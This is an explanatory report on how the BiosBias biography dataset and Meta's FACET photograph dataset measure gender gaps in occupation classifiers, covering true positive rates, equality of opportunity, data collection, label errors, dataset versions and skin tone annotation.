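# How FACET and BiosBias measure gender bias in occupation classifiers, and their limits

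## What an occupation-gender bias test measures

An occupation classifier is a program that picks a person's occupation from a fixed list, based on a text about them or a photograph. An occupation-gender bias test measures whether the classifier identifies occupations as reliably for women as for men. Two public datasets serve this purpose. BiosBias, which some papers call Bias in Bios, is a collection of online biographies that researchers at Microsoft, LinkedIn and two American universities published in 2019. FACET (Fairness in Computer Vision Evaluation) is a collection of photographs that Meta released in 2023.

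Each person in an occupation-gender bias test has an occupation label, such as "nurse", and a group label, such as "female". The occupation label is the correct answer. During the test, the classifier receives neither label, only the text or image, which may still reveal the person's gender through a pronoun, first name or face. The tester compares the classifier's answers with the occupation labels, then uses the group labels to count the correct answers for women and men separately. The same procedure works for other groups, and FACET also has labels for age group and skin tone.

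### Hiring and image search

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built their dataset with online recruiting in mind. Automated systems use people's online profiles to advertise vacancies and find candidates, and their simplest task is to identify a person's current job. Some networking sites store the job in a separate field. Where that field is missing, recruiters often read candidates' websites, which a classifier could do instead. If the classifier misclassifies a surgeon as a nurse, a search for surgeons will miss that person.

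Such omissions can change the make-up of a shortlist. Suppose a pool of 100 surgeons has 20 women and 80 men, and the classifier recognises 14 of the women and 72 of the men. Women are 20% of the pool but 16% of the surgeons the search finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a minority gender's share always shrinks when the classifier recognises its members at a lower rate than the majority's.

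The evidence for image search is less direct. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns text labels for photographs, on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job. The service gave men's portraits about 4.7 occupation-related labels each and women's about 3. The researchers say it shares its underlying technology with Google Image Search. A photograph without an occupation label is presumably harder to find under that occupation.

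In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues scored the gender balance of image search results for 685 occupations on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The average was 0.15 in Google Images and 0.08 in US census data, so the search results overstated the share of men. In an experiment with 423 participants, people who searched for pictures of occupations came away with stronger gender associations than people who searched for text. Neither study traced a skewed search result back to a misclassified photograph, and search results also depend on which photographs people put online. Classifier errors could plausibly affect search results and, through them, people's beliefs, but no one in these studies observed the whole chain.

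### The true positive rate and the gender gap

Bias tests on both datasets are based on the true positive rate, also called recall, which is the share of people with a given occupation label to whom the classifier assigns that label. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 female nurses and 70 of 100 male nurses as nurses, its true positive rate is 90% for female nurses and 70% for male nurses.

The gender gap for an occupation is the rate for women minus the rate for men:

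gender gap (nurse) = P(prediction is nurse | woman, nurse) − P(prediction is nurse | man, nurse)

P is the proportion of the people described after the bar. In the example, the gap is 90 − 70 = +20 percentage points. The gap is positive when the classifier misses men more often and negative when it misses women more often.

Every gender gap in this report is women minus men, so a published figure calculated the other way changes sign. De-Arteaga and colleagues plot their results in this order, and Meta's *Evaluating the fairness of computer vision models* (2023) also uses it, reporting +16.9 points for nurses with the company's image model DINOv2. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the photographs, reports some differences in each direction. Its figure of 16.4 for gardeners is men minus women, so the gender gap is −16.4 points. For FACET, "women"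 and "men" are shorthand for people whom annotators perceived as having more stereotypically female or male attributes, and nobody asked the people in the photographs about their gender.

Each rate has its own denominator, so the gap does not depend directly on how many women and men the dataset contains. If the test set had 1,000 female nurses and the classifier recognised 900 of them, the gap would still be +20 points.

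A classifier's error affects only the true positive rate for the person's actual occupation. When a classifier labels a female surgeon as a nurse, the error lowers the rate for female surgeons but doesn't change the gap for nurses, because the nurse rates cover only people who are nurses. A classifier that labelled women as nurses too readily would therefore score very well on female nurses, while its errors would lower the rates for women in other occupations, so the nurse gap alone would show only part of the pattern.

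For a similar reason, testers report gaps for each occupation instead of one accuracy figure for each gender. Gustafson and colleagues point out that a model could have large biases in opposite directions for two classes and an overall disparity of zero. Invented counts show how:

| Occupation | Women recognised | Men recognised | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +20 points |
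| Surgeon | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | −20 points |
| Both together | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 0 points |

The classifier is 80% accurate for both women and men, but it misses 30% of female surgeons and 10% of male surgeons. One remedy is to add up the absolute values of the gaps between women and men, as Meta did when it summarised its comparison of DINOv2 with two other image models. The gaps then don't cancel, but the total no longer shows which group the model is less accurate for.

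A second weakness of overall accuracy is that common occupations dominate it. BiosBias contains 118,400 biographies of professors, close to 30% of the total, and 1,406 of rappers, so a classifier could misclassify every female rapper with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

### Equality of opportunity

A gender gap of zero in an occupation satisfies a fairness criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro defined for yes-or-no predictions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Among the people for whom the right answer is yes, the same share must get a yes in every group. In the paper's main example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. An occupation test applies the criterion separately to each occupation. For surgeons, the yes-or-no prediction is whether a person is a surgeon.

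Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires a classifier to assign a label to equal shares of women and men. Suppose that 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men in a test set are nurses. A perfect classifier violates demographic parity because it labels 80% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses. It satisfies equality of opportunity because its true positive rate is 100% for both genders, and this is true whatever the mix of women and men in the occupation. The criterion therefore suits occupation tests well, since few occupations have equal numbers of women and men.

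A classifier can have a gap of zero and still perform badly. A program that never gave the answer "nurse" would have a true positive rate of zero for both women and men. The criterion also does not cover false positives, the people whom the classifier wrongly labels as nurses. Hardt and colleagues defined a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Gustafson and colleagues preferred recall because false positives are hard to assign to a group in some of their other tasks. If a model detects a person where the photograph shows none, the tester has no gender to record.

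The word "opportunity" also assumes that a positive prediction benefits the person, which Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome. That assumption fits when a recruiter's search correctly identifies a surgeon. It fits FACET less well because the dataset's categories include patients and people at prayer, so a gap there is better read as a difference in accuracy than as a lost opportunity.

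The calculation uses only each person's true occupation, predicted occupation and group. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and proved that situations with quite different underlying causes can produce identical statistics. A gender gap alone therefore cannot show why the classifier does worse on one group. It also cannot show whether a particular woman would have got a different answer as a man, because errors that favour women and errors that favour men can balance out within one occupation. Finding that out requires a counterfactual test, which changes only the gender cue and checks whether the prediction changes. *GenderBias-VL* (2024) is a benchmark of this type, with 34,581 pairs of questions about computer-generated pictures of workers in 177 occupations.

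### The two datasets

BiosBias contains 397,340 English-language biographies of people in 28 occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues extracted them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took each person's gender, female or male, from the pronouns in the text. The median biography has 72 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Microsoft, which hosts the code for rebuilding the dataset, lists five fields for each record: the occupation, the gender, the full text, the length of the first sentence, and a version of the text without the person's name and obvious gender words. The first sentence states the occupation, so the classifier gets only what follows. In an invented example from De-Arteaga and colleagues, the classifier receives text saying that Nancy Lee graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the correct answer is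 "nurse". LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a slightly smaller copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, keeps only the text, occupation and gender. Men make up 53.9% of the people in it.

FACET contains 31,702 photographs with labels for 49,551 people. Gustafson and colleagues at Meta's AI research division drew the photographs from a larger Meta collection, and paid annotators labelled them by hand. The 52 categories include occupations, such as nurse and farmer, as well as sports and pastimes, such as skateboarder and backpacker. Each record describes one person in a photograph and contains the file name, a box marking the person's position, a main category and sometimes a second one, for instance if the person is both singing and playing the guitar. It also contains the annotators' judgements of gender presentation, age group, skin tone, hair, accessories and lighting. Gender presentation is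 recorded as more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, outside the gender binary, or unknown. For skin tone, three annotators each chose values on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, and the record keeps the number of votes for each step.

BiosBias supplies both training and test data, while FACET supplies only test data. De-Arteaga and colleagues set aside 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation (adjusting a classifier before the final test) and 25% for testing. A researcher can train a classifier on the training set and measure its gender gaps on the test set, then change the training method or delete gender words from the biographies, retrain, and measure again. The researcher therefore controls the data used in at least the last stage of training.

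FACET does not give the tester that control over training, because its terms prohibit training on the annotations. Meta's *FACET Dataset* (2023) limits use of the images and labels to non-commercial evaluation research. The tester has to use a model trained on other data, which the tester often cannot inspect. A gap on FACET therefore describes the finished model, and the dataset offers no direct way to find out which part of the training produced the gap.

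FACET tests therefore often rely on zero-shot classification, which means asking a pretrained model to choose among named labels without training it on examples of the task. Gustafson and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well text matches an image. The tester supplies the names of the 52 categories as text, CLIP scores each one against the photograph, and the highest-scoring category is the prediction. A zero-shot model may still have seen the subject during its original training. CLIP learned from images paired with text from the web, which almost certainly included captioned pictures of nurses, along with whatever patterns those pictures had in who nurses are. Testers can also use a model already trained on the 52 categories. Gustafson and colleagues chose categories that overlap with ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images, partly to make this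 possible.

### Recognising an occupation and generating one

Both datasets test whether a classifier can name the occupation a person already has, so each answer is right or wrong. Chatbots and image generators can instead invent a person to fit an occupation. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared pictures of hospital chief executives from three image generators with the actual share of men in the job, which is 73.2%. Men appeared in all 100 pictures from DALL-E, 96 of 100 from Midjourney and 68 of 100 from Imagen. Because a picture of a male chief executive is not an error in itself, measuring the distortion requires many pictures and an outside standard such as that share.

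Text generators can distort other attributes too. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied how online sources and language models represent the ages of women and men at work. According to Walsh's University of California summary, the women in nearly 40,000 résumés that ChatGPT wrote for the study were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less work experience. A true positive rate does not apply to these résumés, because the people in them do not exist and have no true occupation for a classifier to miss. A model could write résumés like these despite having small gaps on BiosBias and FACET, or fail to recognise real women who are surgeons despite producing balanced pictures of surgeons.

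## How the BiosBias biographies were collected and labelled

A program, not human annotators, labelled the BiosBias biographies. It took each person's occupation from the first sentence of their biography and their gender from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this method to label almost 400,000 people, but the reliability of the labels depends on a few text-matching rules.

### From web page to record

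The biographies come from sixteen Common Crawl snapshots of the web, made between 2014 and 2018. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched the plain-text version of each snapshot for lines that begin with two capitalised words, usually a name, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title. Another word can come before the title, as in "is a registered nurse".

The occupation titles in BiosBias come from the Standard Occupational Classification, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations. The dataset uses the 28 that appeared most often in a search of a small part of Common Crawl: accountant, architect, attorney, chiropractor, comedian, composer, dentist, dietitian, DJ, filmmaker, interior designer, journalist, model, nurse, painter, paralegal, pastor, personal trainer, photographer, physician, poet, professor, psychologist, rapper, software engineer, surgeon, teacher and yoga teacher.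 A few of these combine several titles, so "professor" includes economics professors and other specialists.

The 28 occupations include poets and rappers but not drivers, cleaners or shop assistants, who seldom have a biography online. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the dataset differ from the overall workforce, but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems fair for comparisons of women and men within one occupation, although the results may not carry over to other occupations.

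The search pattern also determines who is in the dataset. Because it requires the verb "is", it misses people whose biographies give their job in the first person ("I am a nurse"), in the past tense, or with another verb ("Maria Lopez works as a nurse").

The same person often has a biography on several websites, so the researchers kept only one of two biographies when the first name, surname and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict. A missing middle name, or a shortened one such as "J" for "James", did not count as a conflict. This rule can wrongly treat two attorneys called John Smith as one person. It can also miss duplicates, because someone whom one website introduces as a physician and another as a professor stays in the dataset twice, under different labels. The researchers did not report how often either error happens.

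Finally, the program marks where the first sentence ends, so that testers can remove it before classification. The invented biography of Nancy Lee goes through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Match the opening | "Nancy Lee" + "is a" + "registered nurse" |
| Assign the occupation | nurse |
| Assign the gender | female, because the next sentence starts with "She" |
| Remove the first sentence | the first 32 characters disappear |
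| Give the classifier the rest | her degree from Lehigh University, then her experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes |

The remaining text mentions surgery but doesn't contain the word "nurse", so the classifier has to infer the occupation from details such as patient support. The text still contains "She" and "Nancy" unless the tester deletes them too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues divided the 397,340 biographies into 258,370 for training, 39,635 for validation and 99,335 for testing. They wanted large validation and test sets because some occupations have few women or few men. They stratified the split by occupation, so each occupation is divided roughly 65/10/25. Rappers, the rarest occupation, therefore have about 350 test biographies. The researchers did not stratify by gender, so the number of women among those 350 depends partly on chance.

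### Gender from pronouns

Third-person English biographies usually call their subject "he" or "she", but some contain both masculine and feminine pronouns, for example when a female dentist's biography also mentions her husband and his practice. Neither the paper nor Microsoft's description of the code explains how the program handles these biographies or those with no gendered pronouns.

One possible rule is to count the pronouns and choose the more frequent gender. *GeBioToolkit* (2019) describes a program that collects Wikipedia biographies and uses this rule. It cites an earlier test on 500 Wikipedia articles, in which the rule never assigned the wrong gender and assigned none to the 12 articles without pronouns. The rule might do worse on BiosBias, because its texts are short and come from all over the web, but the test suggests that pronouns are a good guide to the gender a text gives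 its subject.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the label probably matches the gender the person identifies with. People typically write their own online biographies in the third person, or someone who knows them does, so the pronouns are likely the ones they use.

The researchers also concede that a binary label is a simplification that "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". A person who uses the pronoun "they" is either missing from BiosBias or has the wrong label.

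The researchers also cannot be sure that the people in the dataset wrote their own biographies, and some records suggest that not all of them did. For example, *BIOS_sampled*, an online table of BiosBias records, includes a professor whose text is a quotation about migraine and pregnancy, introduced by "She said". This looks like an extract from a news article, in which case a journalist chose the pronoun.

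Later papers describe the gender label in incompatible ways. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) calls it "perceived gender". Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, write that they use only attributes that people have self-identified, omitting the word "likely" from the original description. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) treats it as the gender of the biography's author, who may not be the person described. The safer, literal description is that the label records which pronouns the biography uses for the person.

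### Errors in the occupation label

The occupation label comes from one job title in one sentence, but many people have more than one job. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of someone who is both a physician and a professor. The first sentence of the professor's biography in *BIOS_sampled* introduces her as a clinical associate professor of neurology, which the program shortened to "professor", and the rest is about migraine. "Physician" would also be a sensible answer, but the test would count it as an error.

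Some of the 28 labels also overlap. Every surgeon is a physician and every yoga teacher is a teacher, so the label counted as correct depends on which word the biography's writer chose. Writers might choose differently for women and men, such as by calling female surgeons "physicians" more often. The labels would then include this difference, and a gender gap calculated from them would not reveal it.

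Biographies also go out of date. A snapshot from 2014 can contain much older pages, and one text in *bias in bios verified software devs only*, a filtered collection on Hugging Face, ends with the date 22 April 2009. Old biographies matter less in a bias test than they would to a recruiter checking someone's current job, because the label and the text come from the same page and are equally old.

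Some biographies still name the job after the first sentence is removed. One includes the phrase "previously worked as a software engineer at Google", and another, in coastalcph's *medical-bios* subset of BiosBias, describes a man as "a practicing Dentist for 20 years". A classifier can take the label directly from such texts, so high accuracy on BiosBias partly reflects simple word matching. Mentions of past jobs can also cause errors when the person has since changed occupation.

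Other texts contain almost no evidence of the job. The creator of the software engineer collection used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to judge whether the person in each of about 6,800 texts with that label was likely to be a software engineer. The model rejected about 900 of them (13%), including one about a guitarist and another about a contestant on the television show *American Ninja Warrior*.

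This figure is not an error rate for the labels, because the model did not see the first sentence, and someone described as playing the guitar can still be a software engineer. Some of the rejections may also be the model's own mistakes. Still, the result suggests that even a very good classifier would miss many of these people. If biographies that reveal little about occupation are more common for one gender, they will contribute to the gender gap.

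De-Arteaga and colleagues published no error rate for either label. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) labelled 20 random records by hand and agreed with BiosBias on all of them, compared with 88% for a set of Wikipedia biographies. They do not say whether they checked the occupation, the gender or both. The sample is too small to rule out a high error rate. If 14% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. No larger audit appears to exist.

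### Versions in circulation

Microsoft distributes code for rebuilding BiosBias but not the biographies themselves. The code searches all sixteen snapshots again, which Microsoft estimates could take four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. Researchers who ran it later got slightly different datasets, and other researchers have copied those datasets.

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues used one such version in a 2020 paper on removing gender information from text representations. *InterFair* (2022) gives the size of this version as 393,423 records, though it wrongly describes BiosBias as the product of a user study. Han and colleagues later ran Ravfogel's scripts and obtained about 396,000 records. The copy on Hugging Face, LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, has 396,189.

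LabHC's copy has 2,766 more records than the Ravfogel version and 1,151 fewer than the original. These counts don't match LabHC's description, in which the copy is the Ravfogel version and is smaller than the original because 5,557 biographies were unavailable.

The figure of 5,557 probably comes from subtracting the 393,423 biographies in the Ravfogel version from a wrong total for the original. That total would be 398,980, which matches the rounded figure of 399,000 that Han and colleagues give. LabHC apparently repeated the result for a different scrape.

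A table in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) supports this explanation. It gives the number of women and men in each occupation of a training set, and the counts add up to 257,478, the size of LabHC's training set. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which uses the biographies as prompts for an image generator, gives the same number.

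| Version | Records | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 397,340 | – |
| Ravfogel version, as described in *InterFair* | 393,423 | −3,917 |
| LabHC's copy | 396,189 | −1,151 |

A loss of 1% or less should hardly affect most results. LabHC's copy omits the first sentence of each biography, which is a more practical drawback because users cannot check an occupation label against the sentence it came from.

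Papers are also hard to compare because researchers split the data differently. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, used a 70/15/15 split for training, validation and testing. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) used an 80/10/10 split of a new crawl, and *InterFair* tested its interactive method on a random sample of 500 biographies. When two papers report different gender gaps, part of the difference may come from having different people in their test sets.

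### Swapped columns in a published table

Prost and colleagues also published a table counting the women and men in each occupation, but its two column headings are swapped. It lists 289 female and 3,696 male dietitians, whereas women make up 93% of the dietitians in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*. It also implies that 85% of surgeons are women, while De-Arteaga and colleagues report 14.6% for their test set.

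The totals confirm that the error affects the whole table. The "female" column adds up to 53.9% of the biographies and the "male" column to 46.1%, the reverse of the shares LabHC gives for its copy. The table also contains 397,907 biographies, 567 more than the total in the same paper's text.

The swap probably did not affect the paper's results. Prost and colleagues report the absolute size of the gender gap, which stays the same if the two groups change places. They also found that men's biographies contain words with stronger male associations, as expected if the labels are correct in the data and swapped only in the table. But anyone who copies the table will get the gender balance of almost every occupation backwards.

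### Subsets and added labels

Some versions of BiosBias add information to the original records. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, split into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. This is the subset coastalcph hosts on Hugging Face.

For 100 of these biographies, annotators marked the words that explain why the text describes the person as, for example, a nurse. In a second version of the task, they marked the words that explain why the person is a nurse and not a physician. In one dentist's biography, they chose "Dental Clinic". Researchers can compare these human rationales with the words a classifier relies on. The rationales do not test the occupation labels, because the annotators were given the occupation in the question.

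In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) made two artificial training and validation sets from the medical subset. In one, all psychologists and nurses are women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians are men. The other has equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The researchers can therefore check how a training method behaves when gender is completely tied to occupation and when the two are unrelated.

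*Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) extended the collection method to French, Spanish and German, using the same kind of search pattern and snapshots from the same years. In languages with gendered job titles, the researchers had to search for both the masculine and feminine forms. The job title in a biography's first sentence can therefore reveal the person's gender as well as their occupation.

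Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, created a version of BiosBias that adds economic status. They used software to find places and institutions in each biography's first sentence and match them to countries, then used World Bank data to classify each country as wealthy or not. They checked more than 200 biographies by hand and found that 93% of the labels were correct. The label describes the country where a person is based, so a poorly paid paralegal in the United States counts as wealthy.

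Many first sentences do not name a place or institution that the software can match. In the version that Han and colleagues used, only about 30% of the biographies have both a gender and an economic label, which leaves 72,578 for training. Their table of these records contains another copying error, because the row of totals gives the figures for high and low economic status in the opposite order from the rows above.

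## How the FACET images were selected and labelled

The annotators whom Gustafson and colleagues paid had to judge each person's job by eye, because a photograph, unlike a biography in BiosBias, has no opening sentence that states it. Nobody asked the people in the photographs what they do for a living, so even FACET's occupation label is a judgement about appearance.

### Choosing the 52 categories

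The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy where, for example, "apple" is below "edible fruit". Gustafson and colleagues took the concepts below "person" and removed those that earlier researchers had marked as offensive, which left 1,239 candidates.

To stay on the list, a category had to have at least 500 images in ImageNet-21k. It also had to be at most five levels below "person" in WordNet, a rough way to keep the categories equally specific. ImageNet-21k has both "doctor" and "surgeon", for instance, but FACET has only "doctor". Finally, the researchers concentrated on trades, sports, art and leisure. These rules left 52 categories, grouped here by type:

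| Type | Categories |
|---|---|
| Mostly jobs (27) | astronaut, bartender, boatman, carpenter, craftsman, disk jockey, doctor, electrician, farmer, fireman, gardener, guard, hairdresser, judge, laborer, lawman, lifeguard, machinist, nurse, referee, repairman, reporter, retailer, seller, soldier, teacher, waiter |
| Music and art (8) | dancer, drummer, flutist, guitarist, painter, sculptor, singer, trumpeter |
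| Sport and travel (12) | backpacker, ballplayer, basketball player, cheerleader, climber, gymnast, horseman, motorcyclist, runner, skateboarder, soccer player, tennis player |
| Other (5) | computer user, patient, prayer (a person praying), speaker, student |

Only about half of FACET's 52 categories are clearly jobs, so an average gap across the whole dataset mixes nurses and electricians with patients and skateboarders. Some papers still describe all 52 as "occupation classes", including *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026). FACET also shares few categories with BiosBias. Nurse, teacher, painter and disk jockey appear in both datasets, and FACET's doctors and reporters roughly correspond to the physicians and journalists in BiosBias.

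The researchers also considered choosing categories by "imageability", a score from earlier work for how easily people can picture a concept. They decided against it because some of the highest-scoring concepts name a demographic group, such as "black woman", and others, such as "mother", are hard to verify in a photograph. An annotator would have to guess whether a feminine-looking adult with a child is the child's mother.

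Some of the 52 categories overlap in ordinary English. A carpenter is also a craftsman, and a retailer is also a seller, so a model that labels a carpenter as a craftsman is wrong only in a technical sense. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that the categories do not overlap because none is directly below another in WordNet, but this is true only of the WordNet hierarchy. Some category names, such as "fireman", also specify a gender.

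### Finding candidate photographs

FACET's photographs are a subset of SA-1B (Segment Anything 1 Billion), a set of 11 million images that Meta licensed from a photo company and used to train a model that outlines objects. SA-1B has no labels for what the images show (Meta, 2023), but each photograph came with a short caption, and Gustafson and colleagues used captions and tags to find likely examples of each category.

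The researchers chose FACET's candidate images from a pool of about 6 million. They first made a list of related words for every category, mostly from WordNet. For rarer categories they added other nouns, such as "flute" for flutists. A program then reduced each image's caption to its base words, so that "The person is playing the flute" became "person", "play" and "flute", and compared these with the lists. The researchers sent the images with the most matches to the annotators.

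FACET aimed for roughly equal numbers of images in each category. It checked 50 images per category by hand to estimate how often the matches between caption words and categories were right, then sent annotators extra images for categories where false matches were common. Later rounds favoured categories that still had few examples. Many categories ran out of suitable captions anyway, and FACET has 4,609 lawmen but only 216 teachers.

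The researchers did not use an image classifier to find candidate images, because its biases could have affected which people entered the dataset. A classifier that failed to recognise female electricians, for example, would have left them out of the test meant to reveal that failure.

Captions can introduce their own bias. If caption writers tend to call a woman in scrubs a nurse and a man in the same scrubs a doctor, the program will propose the two photographs for different categories. It will also miss any electrician whose caption gives only the name of the town. Outside researchers cannot measure these effects because they cannot see the captions. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced SA-1B, explains that Meta's agreement with the photo company forbids publishing them.

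### The annotation stages

The candidates then went through five stages:

| Stage | What annotators did |
|---|---|
| 1. Filtering | Counted the people in each image who matched its likely categories |
| 2. Boxes and categories | Drew a box around each person who matched any of the 52 categories, and chose one or two categories |
| 3. Skin tone | Chose values on the Monk Skin Tone scale, and checked the box and category |
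| 4. Other attributes | Recorded gender presentation, age group, hair, accessories, lighting and visibility |
| 5. Masks | Labelled some of SA-1B's existing outlines as a person, clothing or hair |

In the quick first stage, annotators saw several images at once, with the answer preset to "no person matches", and changed it where necessary. An image failed if nobody matched. It also failed if more than five people matched, because labelling each of them would have taken too long. This stage removed about 80% of the candidate images.

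In the second stage, annotators worked more slowly and considered all 52 categories, so they could correct a misleading caption. They could add a secondary category if a person was doing two activities, like the singing guitarist, or if the person's job was unclear, like someone in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse.

When Gustafson and colleagues test a classifier, they treat both categories as valid. This is reasonable for the singing guitarist, but it could hide bias for people in scrubs. Suppose that ten women and ten men in scrubs all have both labels, and a model calls every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. All 20 answers follow a stereotype, but each counts as correct because it matches one of the person's labels.

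In the third stage, three annotators also checked the category and box each person had been given in the second. If any of them disagreed with either, the image went back for new labels. This makes the occupation labels more reliable than a single judgement would. It may also have changed the mix of people in the dataset, because reviewers are more likely to doubt the label of someone who looks unusual for the job. If they doubted female machinists more often than male ones, fewer female machinists would have kept that label.

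The masks from the fifth stage matter less for occupation tests. They are outlines that SA-1B's model had already drawn. Annotators labelled about 69,000 of them without changing their shape. Testers use them to check whether a model traces people's outlines as accurately for one group as for another.

### Gender presentation and age group

The released file has a separate yes-or-no column for each of the four gender presentation labels. "Unknown" means the annotator chose "cannot be determined". Only 95 people are labelled as presenting outside the gender binary, too few for a useful comparison in any one occupation.

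About 11% of people have no determined gender presentation, but the share depends heavily on what people wear at work. FACET's table of categories gives the number of people whom annotators marked as more female, more male or outside the binary, and subtracting these from the total shows how many are left over:

| Category | People | With a gender presentation label | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
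| Singer | 1,518 | 1,455 | 4% |
| Doctor | 861 | 675 | 22% |
| Nurse | 1,124 | 860 | 23% |
| Fireman | 933 | 708 | 24% |
| Astronaut | 289 | 179 | 38% |

Helmets, surgical masks and protective suits probably explain most of the difference. Gustafson and colleagues point out that many of the doctors and nurses wear more protective equipment than they would have before the COVID-19 pandemic. Measurements of the gender gap for nurses leave out almost a quarter of the nurses in FACET, and the remaining nurses wear clothing that reveals more.

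The age groups are "younger" (under 25), "middle" (25 to 65) and "older" (over 65), and annotators could again choose "cannot be determined", as they did for about 21% of people. The researchers based the limits on United Nations age categories but merged two of them, 25 to 40 and 41 to 65. FACET therefore cannot show whether a model recognises 30-year-old nurses more often than 60-year-old ones.

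Gustafson and colleagues collected several opinions only for skin tone. They relied on one annotator's judgement for each gender and age label, although most people would expect these labels to be the contentious ones.

### Skin tone votes

Skin tone is hard to judge from a photograph because lighting changes how it looks. Gustafson and colleagues also cite research which found that an observer's own skin tone affects the judgement. They therefore collected votes from three annotators, each of whom had to choose at least two neighbouring values on the Monk scale.

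The researchers preferred this scale to the older Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and was originally designed to estimate how easily a person sunburns. The Fitzpatrick scale distinguishes poorly between darker tones, and the researchers cite evidence that it is unreliable for labelling images.

For an invented person, the votes could look like this:

| Monk value | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Released total |
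|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The released file has eleven skin tone columns, one for each Monk value and one for "cannot be determined". This person's row would contain 1, 3, 3 and 1 in the columns for values 4 to 7, and zeros in the other seven. A real example in the paper is a guitarist with one vote for value 3, two for 4, three for 5 and one for 6.

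The totals do not always show how each annotator voted. The same row would result if one annotator had chosen all four values from 4 to 7 and the other two had chosen only 5 and 6. A user of the dataset can see how widely the votes are spread but cannot identify an annotator who consistently chooses darker or lighter values than the others.

Testers also have to decide which group the person belongs to. If one vote is enough, the person counts in four groups. If two votes are necessary, the person counts in groups 5 and 6. Choosing the group with the most votes produces a tie between those two. A tester could also use the average, 5.5.

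Gustafson and colleagues apparently count a person under every value that received at least one vote, because their percentages for the ten values add up to 272%. Their groups therefore overlap heavily, and comparing people at 5 with people at 6 partly compares the same people with themselves. Comparing the two ends of the scale avoids most of this overlap.

The dataset lists skin tone as unknown for 37% of people, but some of them probably have skin tone votes as well. When a case was too hard, annotators were told to mark both the values that seemed right and "cannot be determined". Deleting everyone with an unknown vote may therefore discard usable information, but keeping them includes the least certain cases.

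### How well annotators agree on skin tone

Gustafson and colleagues published no measure of how often FACET's annotators agreed. When asked in a standard questionnaire about their methods whether they had analysed patterns of disagreement, they described common mistakes that annotators made during training, such as drawing the box around a guitar as well as the guitarist. Other studies of the Monk scale give some idea of how often annotators are likely to agree when they use it to label skin tone.

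The most direct figures on annotator agreement come from *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduced another set of images with Monk labels. Its annotators followed a ten-page protocol with instructions to ignore race and lighting. On a subset of images that more than one person labelled, they chose the same value 38.8% of the time but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

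The low exact agreement is compatible with the high alpha because alpha can give partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Annotators were good at placing people in the right part of the scale but could not reliably tell a 4 from a 5. FACET's rule that annotators choose at least two neighbouring values suits this pattern. These agreement figures may not apply to FACET, whose annotators had different training and instructions.

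Annotators can also disagree because they are judging different things. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) compared a small group of professional photographers with a much larger group of trained crowd workers. It also reports that photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to work out the tone of skin that clothing had protected from the sun. The photographers' approach suits FACET better because a model receives only the picture.

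The same project released example images with reference labels from Ellis Monk, the sociologist who created the scale. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* acknowledges that these images show only 19 people, so they are more useful for training annotators than for estimating error rates across a population.

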